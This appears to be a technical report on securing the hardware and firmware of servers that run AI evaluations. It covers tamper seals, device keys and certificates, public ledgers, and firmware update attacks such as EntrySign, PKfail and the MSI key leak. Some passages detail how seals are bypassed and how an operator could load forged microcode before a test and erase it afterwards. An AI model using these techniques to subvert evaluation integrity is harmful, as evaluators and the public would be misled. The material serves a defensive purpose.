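Apple gives the most detailed public account of factory checks on AI servers. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* assumes an attacker with physical access to a server and enough skill to defeat some of its hardware protections. Apple built the original servers around its own chips, so it controls more of the supply chain than most AI companies do.

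The checks begin during manufacture, when Apple lists the server's components and photographs them at high resolution. Staff then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's security hardware only after these checks. A user's device won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

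Imaging can catch much of what a parts list misses, because a photograph can show an added chip or a rewired regulator that reports no data. It can't show a Trojan inside a chip's package or malicious firmware in a part that looks normal. It also can't reveal a change made to the board design before Apple took the first photograph, because every board would match that reference.

Outsiders can't repeat the imaging because they don't have Apple's photographs and can't open a production server to take their own. They can check far more of the software. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that researchers can examine the published software, run it on their own machines and use attestation to confirm that Apple's servers run the same version. For the hardware, they depend on Apple and on an observer whom Apple's account doesn't name. Apple has also commissioned an independent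 audit of its controls over how these servers are provisioned. Such an audit tests whether the controls worked over a period, which makes careless or undocumented exceptions less likely, but the public can't use it to inspect any particular board.

Apple also hides users' identities from the software that assigns requests to servers, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a chosen person's data to it. This defence would help an evaluator less, because a developer that hosts its own evaluation can run the test on the server it has altered, unless the evaluator picks the machine at random.

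In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every Google machine in the service. Apple can add hardware to the ledger but can't erase an entry unnoticed. Software attestation for parts that could leak user data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One is Google's Titan security chip, which Google Cloud says checks the start-up process and the hardware platform. An attacker would have to defeat two companies' hardware to give a convincing false report.

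The announcement doesn't mention photographing the Google machines, and Apple said that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. A ledger lists the machines Apple admitted, so it would also include any machine that someone altered before admission. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the extra roots of trust also require users to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. This trade-off seems good for an evaluator if a false report requires both vendors to fail, but it is bad if a flaw in either is enough to expose the weights or the tests.

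### Seals, storage and repairs

A tamper-evident seal is meant to break or change visibly when someone opens the case, so that the owner knows to repeat the checks. But in the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 kinds of seal and found that one person with readily available tools could open them and then restore or replace them without leaving signs that the usual inspection would catch. For most kinds, this took only minutes.

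Seals with a random pattern, such as glitter set in varnish over a screw, are harder to copy than ordinary seals. The manufacturer photographs the pattern and sends the picture to the evaluator by a separate route, and the evaluator must compare it carefully with the seal on arrival. The seals also have to cover every way into the case, including removable drives and power supplies. A tamper switch adds an electronic record that the case was opened, which is useful if the switch keeps working without mains power and the operator can't reset it.

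Ruiloba Portilla notes that some manufacturers can also lock the server so that it won't start until the customer enters a secret shared only with the manufacturer. A thief or a courier then can't easily start the machine and change its settings, but the lock doesn't prevent someone from soldering a part to the board while the power is off.

Between the tests, a custody log should record where the server was, who had access to it, and each seal's number and when it was applied or removed. The evaluator or a neutral party should hold a copy that the operator can't edit. Spare parts need the same treatment, because an attacker who can't reach the sealed server may be able to tamper with a spare GPU before it's installed.

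Repairs are common enough to plan for. In 2024, Meta reported 220 interruptions from faults in GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would have about 0.7 such faults a year. Many would need only a restart, but a server that runs evaluations for several years will probably need a technician at some point.

If a technician replaces a failed GPU, the comparison will report a mismatch because the new GPU isn't on the original parts list. The Trusted Computing Group's format allows a supplementary certificate that records the change. The evaluator should check who signed it, since a repair contractor's signature is weaker evidence than the manufacturer's if the developer hired the contractor. The evaluator must also remove the old GPU's identifier from the list of accepted devices, because the old GPU may still contain a working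 key, and someone could repair the GPU or extract the key after it leaves the building.

After a technician replaces a GPU, the evaluator has to inspect the whole server again, not just the new GPU, repeat the firmware and parts checks, and apply new seals before the next test. The technician broke the seal to fit the GPU and could reach the memory slots, regulators and management controller while the case was open. The earlier photographs and comparisons only show the server before it was opened. Replacing the main board usually changes the TPM as well, and then the server needs a new platform certificate.

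An unrecorded opening of the case is worse. If an evaluator finds a broken seal on Friday and last saw it intact on Monday, every result since Monday is in doubt, because nobody can tell when the case was opened. Inspecting the seals immediately before and after each evaluation limits the doubt to the results of a single evaluation.

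## Giving each device a key and a certificate

Seals and parts lists help someone who can inspect the server in person. A remote verifier sees only a signature and a certificate chain, which depend on two steps at the factory. The chip acquires a secret, and the vendor signs a certificate for the matching public key. If either step goes wrong, guarding the server afterwards can't fix it.

### Three ways to give a chip its secret

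The simplest method is injection, in which a machine at the factory generates a secret and writes it into the chip, usually by burning tiny fuses. The vendor knows which public key to certify because its own machine produced the key pair. But the secret exists outside the chip, at least briefly, so anyone who controls the machine, its backups or its link to the chip could copy it. Some vendors keep copies on purpose. *Intel SGX Explained* (Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas, 2016) reports that Intel burned one secret into each processor and also stored it in a database, so that it could later recognise genuine processors. Each processor generated a second secret internally, which Intel did not record.

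A store of injected secrets is an attractive target. Nobody seems to have publicly reported a theft of attestation keys from a vendor, but in 2011 intruders stole the factory secrets behind SecurID, the login tokens sold by the security company RSA. RSA later confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, and it offered customers new tokens.

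With on-chip generation, the chip makes a key pair from its own random numbers and exports only the public key, so the factory has no database of private keys to steal. Apple uses this method for the Secure Enclave, the security processor in its devices. It collects the public key during manufacture, issues a certificate for it, and looks up that certificate when the device requests an attestation. An attacker could still extract a private key through a test port left open or a hidden change to the circuit, and an outsider may be able to calculate it if the random numbers are poor.

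It is hard for the vendor to verify that the public key came from a chip. The chip can sign a request with its new private key, but this proves only that someone holds the key, and a laptop could produce the same kind of request. Vendors therefore rely on the production line, where test equipment reads the public key directly from a chip in its socket. They also have to stop anyone from adding other keys to the file that stores the collected keys.

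A TPM allows a stronger check, because it can hold keys that two different companies have certified. In the switch trays that NVIDIA (2025) describes, NVIDIA certifies the TPM's attestation key, and the TPM's manufacturer certifies a separate endorsement key that can only decrypt. In the Trusted Computing Group's standard procedure, the certifying authority encrypts a random number so that a TPM will reveal it only if it holds both keys. A correct reply shows that the attestation key is inside a TPM that the manufacturer has certified, so the check is only as reliable as the manufacturer's certificates.

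The third method, a physically unclonable function (PUF), derives the secret from tiny, uncontrollable manufacturing differences between chips. The usual kind reads memory cells at power-on, before any program has written to them. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on slight mismatches between its transistors, and most cells settle the same way every time.

Because a few cells vary, the chip needs error correction. At the factory it takes a reading *r*, picks a random string *c* from an error-correcting code, and stores

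*h* = *r* ⊕ *c*,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. A later reading *r′* will differ slightly from *r*, so *r′* ⊕ *h* gives *c* with a few wrong bits. The chip corrects these and hashes *c* to get its key. Anyone may read *h*, because it doesn't reveal the key without *r*.

Scanning a switched-off chip of this kind reveals no stored key. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that the secret still travels over wires and through registers whenever the chip rebuilds it, and laboratory probes may be able to read it there. The term "unclonable" is also too strong, because in 2013 researchers in Berlin read the start-up pattern of one chip's memory and edited the circuit of a second chip until it produced the same pattern.

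Petrie and Aarne suggest building a PUF into the enclosure around an AI chip. The PUF would derive the key from measurements of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, so cutting through the wall would destroy the key. Unlike an intrusion sensor, this design needs no battery, but rebuilding the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

Gloria Z writes that the origin of a key always has to be taken on trust, unless a method such as a PUF ties the identity to the chip. This seems to overstate what a PUF does. A PUF makes the secret harder to copy, but the vendor must still read out the public key at the factory and sign a certificate for it. An insider could substitute a key that didn't come from a chip, as they could when keys are generated on-chip.

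Vendors often say that they "fuse" a key into a chip, which could mean either injection or on-chip generation. An evaluator should therefore ask whether any machine other than the chip ever held the secret.

### Deriving a new key at each stage of start-up

Even if nobody copies a device's single permanent key at the factory, any firmware that can use the key can sign anything, including a false claim about which firmware is running. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by giving each stage of start-up its own key, which depends on the code that has loaded so far.

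The chip starts with a device secret *U*, which it acquired in one of the three ways above. Code in read-only memory hashes the first piece of updatable code and computes

*s*₁ = HMAC(*U*, HASH(code₁)).

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can work back from the output to the key. The read-only code then locks *U* until the next restart, so no later software can read it. Each stage repeats the step for the one that follows:

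*s*ᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ, HASH(codeᵢ₊₁)).

A fixed procedure turns each secret into a key pair. Before handing over control, each stage signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and code hash, then erases its own secret. The resulting certificate chain is also a record of what the device loaded.

Suppose an attacker replaces code₂ with a malicious version. Its hash is different, so *s*₂ and the key pair are different too, and the certificate that stage 1 signs contains the malicious code's hash instead of the approved one. The malicious code has a valid key, but it can't get the approved code's key. AMD also binds its attestation keys to firmware versions, though it derives them differently.

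DICE doesn't help if an attacker takes over approved code after it has loaded, because that code already has the approved key. It also fails completely if someone learns *U*. The firmware hashes aren't secret, so that person can compute the device's keys for every past and future firmware version. A factory that injected *U* and kept a copy could do this for every chip it made.

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the factory's certificates and the start-up certificates form a six-level chain in BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network card with its own processors.

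| Level | Where the certificate comes from | What the verifier learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | NVIDIA includes them in the firmware image | Which authorities stand between NVIDIA's root and the device |
| 4 | The factory installs it in write-protected memory | Which individual device this is |
| 5 | The card makes it at each start and keeps it in temporary memory | The hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable code |
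| 6 | The card makes it at each start and keeps it in temporary memory | The hash of the main firmware, and the public key for checking the card's measurements |

None of these certificates is secret. The first three can sit in an ordinary firmware image because the verifier has its own copy of the root key and would detect a substitute. Level 4 is the only certificate the factory has to make separately for each card, and it is where a dishonest factory could do the most damage.

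To check a card, the verifier requests the whole chain through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. It follows the signatures from the root down to level 6, compares the two firmware hashes with reference values, and uses the level 6 key to check the signature on the measurements. BlueField-3 follows a draft of the DICE standard and puts the hashes under an identifier that the official registry reserves for a different structure. General-purpose checking software may skip or misread the hashes as a result, so an evaluator who uses it should test it on a real card.

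The chain occupies the first of several numbered slots, and a customer can install its own certificate chains in the others. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows the same arrangement for the newer ConnectX-9 network card.

### Certificates without chips

The most serious threat to this system is a forger who has no chip and needs only a level 4 certificate for a key pair on a laptop. The forger can then sign the lower levels and include the approved hashes. Inspecting servers would not reveal the fraud, because no server has been altered.

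Asad and colleagues describe AMD's design as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. But that one party may have many places where a certificate can be wrongly issued. For the TPMs in its switch trays, NVIDIA's root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies an authority for each manufacturing site. The site authorities sign the certificates for individual devices, so an attacker who controls one of them can issue false device certificates without controlling the root.

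This structure limits the damage if an attacker compromises one site authority. NVIDIA can revoke that authority without affecting the others, but this would also invalidate the genuine devices it certified. An evaluator that knows where its server was made can also refuse certificates from every other site.

The usual first defence is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a signing key and uses it on request without releasing it. An HSM stops a thief from copying the key, but it will sign whatever an authorised computer sends. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, kept its signing keys in HSMs. In 2011 an intruder took over the computers that controlled the HSMs and obtained at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. The intruder also tampered with the logs, so investigators could not be sure they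 had found every fraudulent certificate.

Requiring several people to approve each use of a key makes such an intrusion harder and protects against a single dishonest employee. ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system, does this for the system's top-level signing key. At least three of a site's seven trusted outsiders must attend a scripted ceremony to activate the HSM, and ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the recording. This is strong protection for a root key that signs a few times a year.

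A recorded signing ceremony with several approvers works less well for device certificates. A factory that makes 100,000 chips in 30 days, running day and night, needs a new certificate every 26 seconds, so nobody can examine each one in a ceremony. The approvers can sign a batch instead, but a batch is a long file of random-looking numbers, and they couldn't tell 20 extra keys from the others. A recording wouldn't reveal the extra keys either, and it misses anything that happens between ceremonies. Having several approvers also doesn't help much if they all work for the same company and a government orders that company to cooperate.

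### Counting keys against chips

A public ledger lets outsiders look for extra keys themselves. The vendor publishes an entry for every device key it certifies, in a form that makes later changes visible. The ledger doesn't need to reveal who bought which chip, since an entry can be just a hash of the certificate.

Suppose that a vendor makes 100,000 chips and the ledger lists 100,020 keys. At least 20 keys belong to no chip. The mismatch shows that something is wrong with that production run, though not which keys are spare. This check works only if someone other than the vendor counts the chips exactly. One spare key is enough to fake an evaluation, so an estimate accurate to 0.1%, which could be off by 100 chips, would be useless.

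A careful insider would make sure the numbers match. The table lists four ways to obtain 20 fake devices and shows which methods two simple checks would catch.

| What the insider does | Chips shipped | Keys on the ledger | Does counting reveal it? | Does refusing unlisted keys help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 fake keys to the ledger | 100,000 | 100,020 | Yes | No, the fake keys are on the list |
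| Certifies 20 fake keys and keeps them off the ledger | 100,000 | 100,000 | No | Yes, verifiers reject all 20 |
| Lists 20 fake keys in place of 20 genuine ones | 100,000 | 100,000 | No | Indirectly, because 20 buyers find that their chips don't work |
| Lists 20 fake keys and reports 20 scrapped chips as shipped | 99,980 | 100,000 | Only if an outsider counts the chips that leave | No, the fake keys are on the list |

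The fraud in the second row is the easiest for an insider to arrange, and a ledger has no effect on it unless verifiers refuse unlisted keys. Google set a precedent with website certificates. After cases such as DigiNotar, it promoted public logs of them, and since 2018 its Chrome browser has rejected new certificates from public authorities unless they come with proof of logging. That rule gives honest authorities a reason to log everything and makes a secret certificate useless against most visitors.

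Ledgers of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so a device can prove that its key is listed without sending the whole list. For 100,020 entries, the proof contains only about 17 hashes, because each hash halves the number of possible positions and 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The operator of the ledger could still show different versions to different people, so the people who rely on it need to check that they all see the same hash at the top of the tree.

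A count against production would need a list of everything the manufacturer has certified. Apple's ledger of Google's machines isn't enough, because it covers only one customer's machines, and Apple hasn't said whether outsiders can read it.

Petrie and Aarne propose a way to avoid depending on a single list of public keys. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put an auditable processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-evident enclosure, to check what the chip is used for. These processors encrypt messages to one another, so each needs a reliable list of the others' public keys. The manufacturer would normally provide this list, and NVIDIA already supports something similar for customers who check attestations without a network connection. For an agreement between several countries, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors manufacturing should publish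 its own list, so that anyone could compare them.

With three monitors, a key that appears in only one table would be immediately noticeable. The parties would also have to agree on which keys to accept. If a key must be in all three tables, one party can disable a rival's chips by leaving out their keys. If one table is enough, any party can add a fake key. Accepting keys that appear in at least two tables prevents both, as long as no two parties collude.

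The proposal addresses over-issue well, but it requires monitors to be present when each chip first reports its public key, so it can't cover AI chips that vendors have already sold. The monitors also see only the public key, so they can't tell whether the chip generated the private key well or whether someone has a copy of it.

### Two failures in practice

Both of the following failures produced keys that looked valid to the people relying on them, and both went unnoticed for years.

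**ROCA** affected RSA keys that Infineon's security chips generated internally. An RSA public key includes the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Choosing primes at random takes time on a small chip, so Infineon's software used a shortcut. Every prime had the form

*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of many small primes and is the same for all keys of a given length. Only *k* and *a* were random. A 256-bit prime made this way contained only about 99 bits of randomness. Researchers led by Matúš Nemec at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the pattern by studying public keys, without seeing the software, and disclosed it in October 2017. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key less than $100.

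The flaw had been present since at least 2012, in chips that had passed Common Criteria certification. It affected TPMs in laptops from several manufacturers, security tokens and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia suspended the cards' certificates in November 2017 and let holders switch to a different type of key by updating the card. Computer makers issued new TPM firmware, but it couldn't strengthen existing keys, so users also had to generate new ones. Some devices had software that couldn't be updated, so their owners needed replacements.

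ROCA shows that generating a key on the chip can keep it from the factory, but doesn't protect it if the generation algorithm is flawed. Outsiders could recover the keys whether or not Infineon held copies. The same pattern made weak keys easy to recognise, and the researchers published a tool that tests a public key almost instantly. An evaluator should run known tests of this kind on every RSA device key it accepts, although they would not reveal an undiscovered flaw.

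**PKfail** happened because some manufacturers didn't follow procedure. Secure Boot, which stops a PC from starting unapproved software, depends on a platform key that each manufacturer should create for its own products. The firmware supplier American Megatrends gave manufacturers sample firmware with a test key whose certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST", but some never replaced the key. In 2022 someone published one of the private test keys on GitHub, protected only by a four-character password.

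The security company Binarly reported the problem in July 2024. It listed almost 900 affected products, including models from Dell, Intel and Supermicro, and found untrusted test keys in more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection. The oldest of these images dated from 2012. Anyone with the leaked key and administrator access to an affected machine could approve malicious start-up software. Manufacturers released firmware updates that installed new platform keys, but each machine stayed vulnerable until its owner applied the update.

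A platform key authorises software but doesn't sign attestations, so PKfail didn't let anyone forge an evaluation result directly. A measurement of the start-up software could still have shown that it had been changed. Shipping evaluation hardware with a shared test key for attestation would be much worse, because everyone who had worked with the sample firmware could sign results. Evaluators can catch the obvious cases by checking that no two devices report the same public key and that no certificate in the chain contains words such as "test" or "sample".

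### Adding the evaluator's own certificate

The free slots on cards such as BlueField-3 let an evaluator depend less on the vendor's certificates. The evaluator inspects a new server, checks the vendor's chain once, and then signs its own certificate for the device. Its verifier then accepts only devices with certificates the evaluator has signed, so it will reject a fake device that someone at the vendor certifies later.

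The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, maintains Caliptra, an open security block for processors. Caliptra reserves certificate slot 0 for the vendor, slot 2 for the owner and slot 3 for a tenant (a customer who rents the machine). Nobody can change the vendor's certificate chain. The owner can use that chain to open a secure connection to the device before installing a new chain, which prevents someone intercepting the connection from substituting a different key.

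The evaluator still relies on the vendor's authority during enrolment. If the device is fake at that point, the evaluator will certify it anyway. Enrolment should therefore take place with the server in front of the evaluator, after the inspection and before the server goes to the operator.

The evaluator's certificate doesn't make the chip more trustworthy. The private key is still inside the vendor's chip, and the vendor's circuits and firmware still produce the measurements that the key signs. A new certificate doesn't help if the factory kept a copy of the device secret, if the chip's random numbers are weak, or if someone later extracts the key from the running machine.

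The developer may also object to relying on the evaluator's certificate alone. In the Attestable Audits protocol, the developer releases its weights after checking an attestation. If it accepted only the evaluator's certificate, a dishonest evaluator could certify a key on its own laptop and receive the weights in readable form. A developer should therefore require the vendor's chain as well, or enrol the device itself, using a separate slot. A third party who reads the published result can likewise choose to trust the vendor, the evaluator or both. Requiring both chains is safest, because a forger would then need two false certificates.

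Some components have no free slot for another party's certificate. NVIDIA (2026) states that its external roots of trust, separate security chips that guard the firmware of other components, don't support certificates from anyone else. A certificate on a network card doesn't cover the GPUs beside it, because they sign with their own keys.

For such parts, the evaluator can keep a private list of the public keys it saw during enrolment and refuse all others. This gives nearly the same protection and needs no help from the vendor. The list should contain each device's long-term public key, such as the one in level 4 of the BlueField-3 chain, because the lower keys change with every firmware update. A list of serial numbers would be weaker, since a dishonest certifying authority could put a genuine chip's serial number in a certificate for a fake key. A list of keys is easy to keep for the eight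 GPUs in one server, but a certificate is more practical when many verifiers need to recognise a device, because the device can present it to each of them.

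## Deciding who may change the firmware

A device can leave the factory with a sound key and become untrustworthy later, when someone installs new firmware. Arm's *Security Risk Assessment* calls an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", because anyone who can get an update accepted can run their own code on the device. Before the test begins, an evaluator therefore has to find out who can approve updates for each component, and should have a say in who that is.

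### From source code to a running device

The processors, GPUs, network cards, drives and management controller in a server each run their own firmware, often from different suppliers. Each update goes through the steps below, and an attacker may need to compromise only one of them.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Engineers read each change to the source code | They approve a hidden backdoor or miss a flaw | XZ Utils, 2024: a trusted contributor added a backdoor |
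| Build | A build server turns the source into an image, the file that the device will run | Someone adds code that isn't in the source | SolarWinds, 2020: the company signed and shipped the result |
| Signing | The vendor signs the approved image | A thief copies the key, or an insider signs something else | MSI, 2023 |
| Distribution | Customers download the image from the vendor | An intruder replaces the file on the server | ASUS, 2018 |
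| Check | Fixed boot code or existing firmware verifies the signature | The checking code has a flaw | AMD and Supermicro, 2025 |
| Installation | The device stores the new image and restarts | Power fails halfway, or the file changes after the check | Infected HPE controllers blocked updates and reported success |
| Recovery | The device restores a good image after a failure | The backup contains the flaw that let the attacker in | A risk that NIST's guidelines describe |

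IETF's *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (2021) describes how a device usually checks a firmware image. The image comes with a signed manifest that states the image's hash and the kind of device it is for. The device hashes the image, compares the result with the hash in the manifest, and verifies the manifest's signature with a public key it already holds.

A valid signature doesn't rule out every attack on this process. PSA Certified, a certification scheme for connected devices, also lists rolling back to old firmware, skipping a required intermediate update, and altering a file after it is checked but before it is used. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone with physical access can make an unprotected device accept unsigned firmware by disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check.

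### Protect, detect, recover

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018), the US government's guideline for firmware security, sets out three duties: protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that get through, and recover quickly and securely. Newer projects still use the same three, including OpenPRoT in *Firmware Resiliency*, part of its open specification for roots of trust.

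In the public draft of these guidelines, Regenscheid (2017) distinguishes between authentic and authorised updates, which a signature check tends to conflate. An update is authentic if it comes from the manufacturer and nobody has altered it. It is authorised if someone with the right to change this particular machine, normally its owner, has agreed to it. If a developer hosts its own evaluation, the manufacturer vouches for the update's authenticity, the developer authorises it, and the evaluator has no say in either.

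The draft also permits a local update path that accepts unsigned firmware if someone shows they are physically present, for example by pressing a button on the board. This helps an honest owner repair a broken machine. Regenscheid warns that it also exposes devices to dishonest administrators, and the guidelines don't cover physical defences against them. An evaluator should ask the server maker whether any component has such a path, then have it disabled or put it behind a seal.

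Two of the draft's points about recovery also matter for an evaluation. A device that restores the version the attacker exploited will probably be compromised by the same attack again. Overwriting the altered firmware can also destroy the evidence of what it did, so the evaluator should save a copy first. Without that copy, it may be impossible to tell whether the altered firmware affected a result.

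### A stolen signing key

In March 2023 a ransomware group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards, and took about 1.5 terabytes of source code, databases and private keys. It later published some of them. The firmware security company Binarly (2023) analysed the files and found keys for signing firmware images for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Early press reports, including Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, gave 116 for Boot Guard. These figures are for product models, and MSI doesn't appear to have published how many machines there are.

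Boot Guard makes an Intel-based computer check its first piece of updatable firmware before running it. The computer's manufacturer creates the signing key and permanently burns a hash of the public key into the hardware. Someone who steals the private key must still write to the machine's firmware storage, either by using administrator access together with another flaw or by opening the case. The operator of an evaluation server already has administrator access and can open the case.

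MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. That protects customers from being tricked into installing malicious firmware, but it doesn't stop an operator who wants to install it. MSI could replace an image-signing key by shipping firmware that trusts a new one, but it can't change the Boot Guard key hash in machines it has already sold. By NIST's criteria, Boot Guard offered these machines protection but no way to recover once the key leaked.

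Intel said that manufacturers generate these keys and that the keys are not Intel's signing keys. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* objects that good guidance is of little use if nobody checks whether shipped products follow it. The objection has looked stronger since March 2025, when a researcher told Binarly that a firmware update package from the laptop maker Clevo contained Boot Guard private keys.

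As with PKfail, the stolen keys don't sign attestations, and uncompromised code at a lower level would still report the malicious firmware's unfamiliar hash. A verifier should therefore accept only specific hashes, rather than anything signed with the vendor's keys.

### A compromised update server

Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed an altered version of ASUS Live Update, a preinstalled program that updated the firmware, drivers and applications on ASUS computers. Kaspersky, which discovered the attack and named it ShadowHammer, reported in March 2019 that the altered program carried genuine ASUS signatures and came from ASUS's own servers. The attackers therefore needed access to those servers and a way to sign with ASUS's certificates.

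More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers had installed the altered program, and Kaspersky estimated that over a million people had it in total. ASUS said a small number of devices were affected. The figures differ partly because the companies defined an affected device differently. The malware compared each computer's network address with a built-in list and downloaded its next stage only if it found a match. Kaspersky extracted about 600 of these listed addresses from its samples.

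ASUS released a corrected version, 3.6.8, with additional checks and encryption, strengthened its servers and offered a tool for finding affected machines. The attack shows how a signed update can pass a customer's checks and stay dormant on nearly every machine that receives it. Testing the update on a spare server would have revealed the attack only if that server's address was on the list. The attack doesn't show that anyone altered ASUS firmware, because the program was ordinary software that delivered firmware.

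### A flawed signature check

Microcode is firmware that controls how a processor carries out some instructions. AMD processors accept a microcode update only if it passes a signature check. In 2024, researchers at Google found a way to make the processors accept updates that AMD had not signed, and named the flaw EntrySign.

A signature covers a hash of a file, so the check is only as strong as the hash function. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, reproduces Google's explanation that AMD had used AES-CMAC, a function designed for a different purpose. CMAC lets two people who share a secret key *K* detect changes to their messages. It divides the message into blocks *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and updates a running value *c* at each block. Leaving out a special step at the last block, the rule is

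*c*ᵢ = *E*(*K*, *c*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ᵢ),

where *E* is encryption and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, as before. Anyone who knows *K* can also run the encryption backwards. They can rewrite most of the message and then calculate one block that brings *c* back to its original value. The final value is unchanged, so the old signature still fits.

Every processor needs *K* to perform the check, so extracting it from one chip is enough to attack all the chips that share it. Google found that AMD had used an example key from a NIST publication in its Zen processors, from the first generation to at least the fourth. AMD hashed both its public key and the contents of the update this way, and the team could forge both.

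The attacker needs administrator access to the host machine, which a server's operator has. Solar Designer also reproduces Google's advisory, in which Google's team demonstrated the flaw with microcode that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The microcode marked the number as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it, but an attacker could omit the mark. As with the random-number Trojan, the operator could then guess a TEE's private key.

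An attacker can also erase malicious microcode after using it, unlike a hardware Trojan, which stays in the silicon for an inspector to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*, microcode loaded while a machine is running disappears when the machine restarts. An operator could load malicious microcode before a test and restart the server afterwards to remove it.

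AMD's bulletin first covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025. For servers, that means every EPYC generation from the 7001 to the 9005 series. Neither company says how many machines are affected. AMD's fix replaces the weak hash function and updates the chip's security processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any microcode. A remote user can confirm the fix by checking the attestation report against the minimum values listed in the bulletin.

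The repair went through several companies before it reached a server:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD gives its customers a confidential fix |
| 21 January 2025 | A Google researcher notices that an ASUS download page mentions the fix |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google disclose the flaw |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes the details and its tools |
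| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds Zen 5, with the fix for its newest servers still due that month |

Equipment makers thus had the fix 35 days before the ASUS page revealed that a flaw existed, and 48 days before AMD and Google disclosed it. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that ASUS took the page down. Server makers then had to add the fix to their own firmware. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still warns that an operating-system update can't fully solve the problem and that customers need firmware from the equipment maker, so an evaluator who follows only AMD's bulletins could assume that a server is safe before its manufacturer has released the fixed firmware.

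### Management controllers

The management controller can install firmware on other components, so a flaw in its own update check can affect the whole server. NVIDIA's security researchers found such a flaw, which Supermicro fixed in January 2025. Binarly then found a way around the fix, as well as a second, similar flaw. Supermicro published fixes for both in September 2025.

All three flaws arose because the controller relied on a table in the update file to determine which regions to hash. An attacker could add a false table that pointed to a copy of the genuine, signed contents, and put malicious code where the controller would actually run it. The signature check passed because the controller hashed the copy instead of the malicious code. Binarly reported that one of the two newer flaws also defeated the controller's hardware root of trust.

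The attacker needs administrator access to the controller and gains control that survives reinstalling the operating system. In its bulletin, Supermicro listed the affected board models but not the number of machines, and said it knew of no attacks. Intruders may also be able to get administrator access. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, management software that many server makers use, to get in without a password.

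The failed fix is a good reason to ask who retested a patch. The evaluator can also reduce the risk by connecting the management controller only to a separate network and disconnecting that network during a test, but this works only if the operator can't reconnect it.

### When the signature is genuine

Better keys and better checking code would have stopped most of these attacks, but neither helps if the vendor itself signs malicious firmware. A government might order the vendor to do so, and the order could cover a single machine. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone by writing and signing software that would run only on that phone. Apple refused and challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after another company unlocked the phone. Another vendor might comply, and if the order were secret, the public might never learn of it.

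A targeted update is hard to find because other customers never receive it. The vendor can also replace it with the normal version after the test. A device that has run such an update may produce a valid attestation, since the vendor's certificate chain covers both the chip and the firmware.

Gloria Z argues that attestation is meaningful only if companies also publish logs of their software or let outsiders audit the source code. The four main remedies for firmware each cover a different part of the problem.

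**Reproducible builds** would expose code that someone added during the build, as attackers did at SolarWinds. They don't reveal a flaw already in the source, and they are impossible for the closed firmware that most AI hardware still uses.

**A public log of releases** records the hash of every image the vendor signs. A verifier that refuses unlisted hashes forces the vendor to list even a targeted image publicly. The log can't show whether the code is harmful, so somebody has to read the code. For example, an image that stays dormant except on one server could appear in the log as an ordinary release. The verifier also gets the hash from the device, so malicious firmware that controls the measurement can report a listed hash.

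**Approval by several parties** stops any one of them from changing the firmware alone. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor guarding an AI chip should accept an update only if enough named parties have approved it, with different rules for different kinds of update. If *k* of *n* parties must approve, an attacker needs *k* of them to install malicious firmware and *n* − *k* + 1 of them to block a legitimate patch. Requiring the vendor, developer and evaluator all to agree makes malicious firmware hardest to install, but it lets any one of them veto a patch, so a dishonest developer could block the fix for a flaw it was exploiting.

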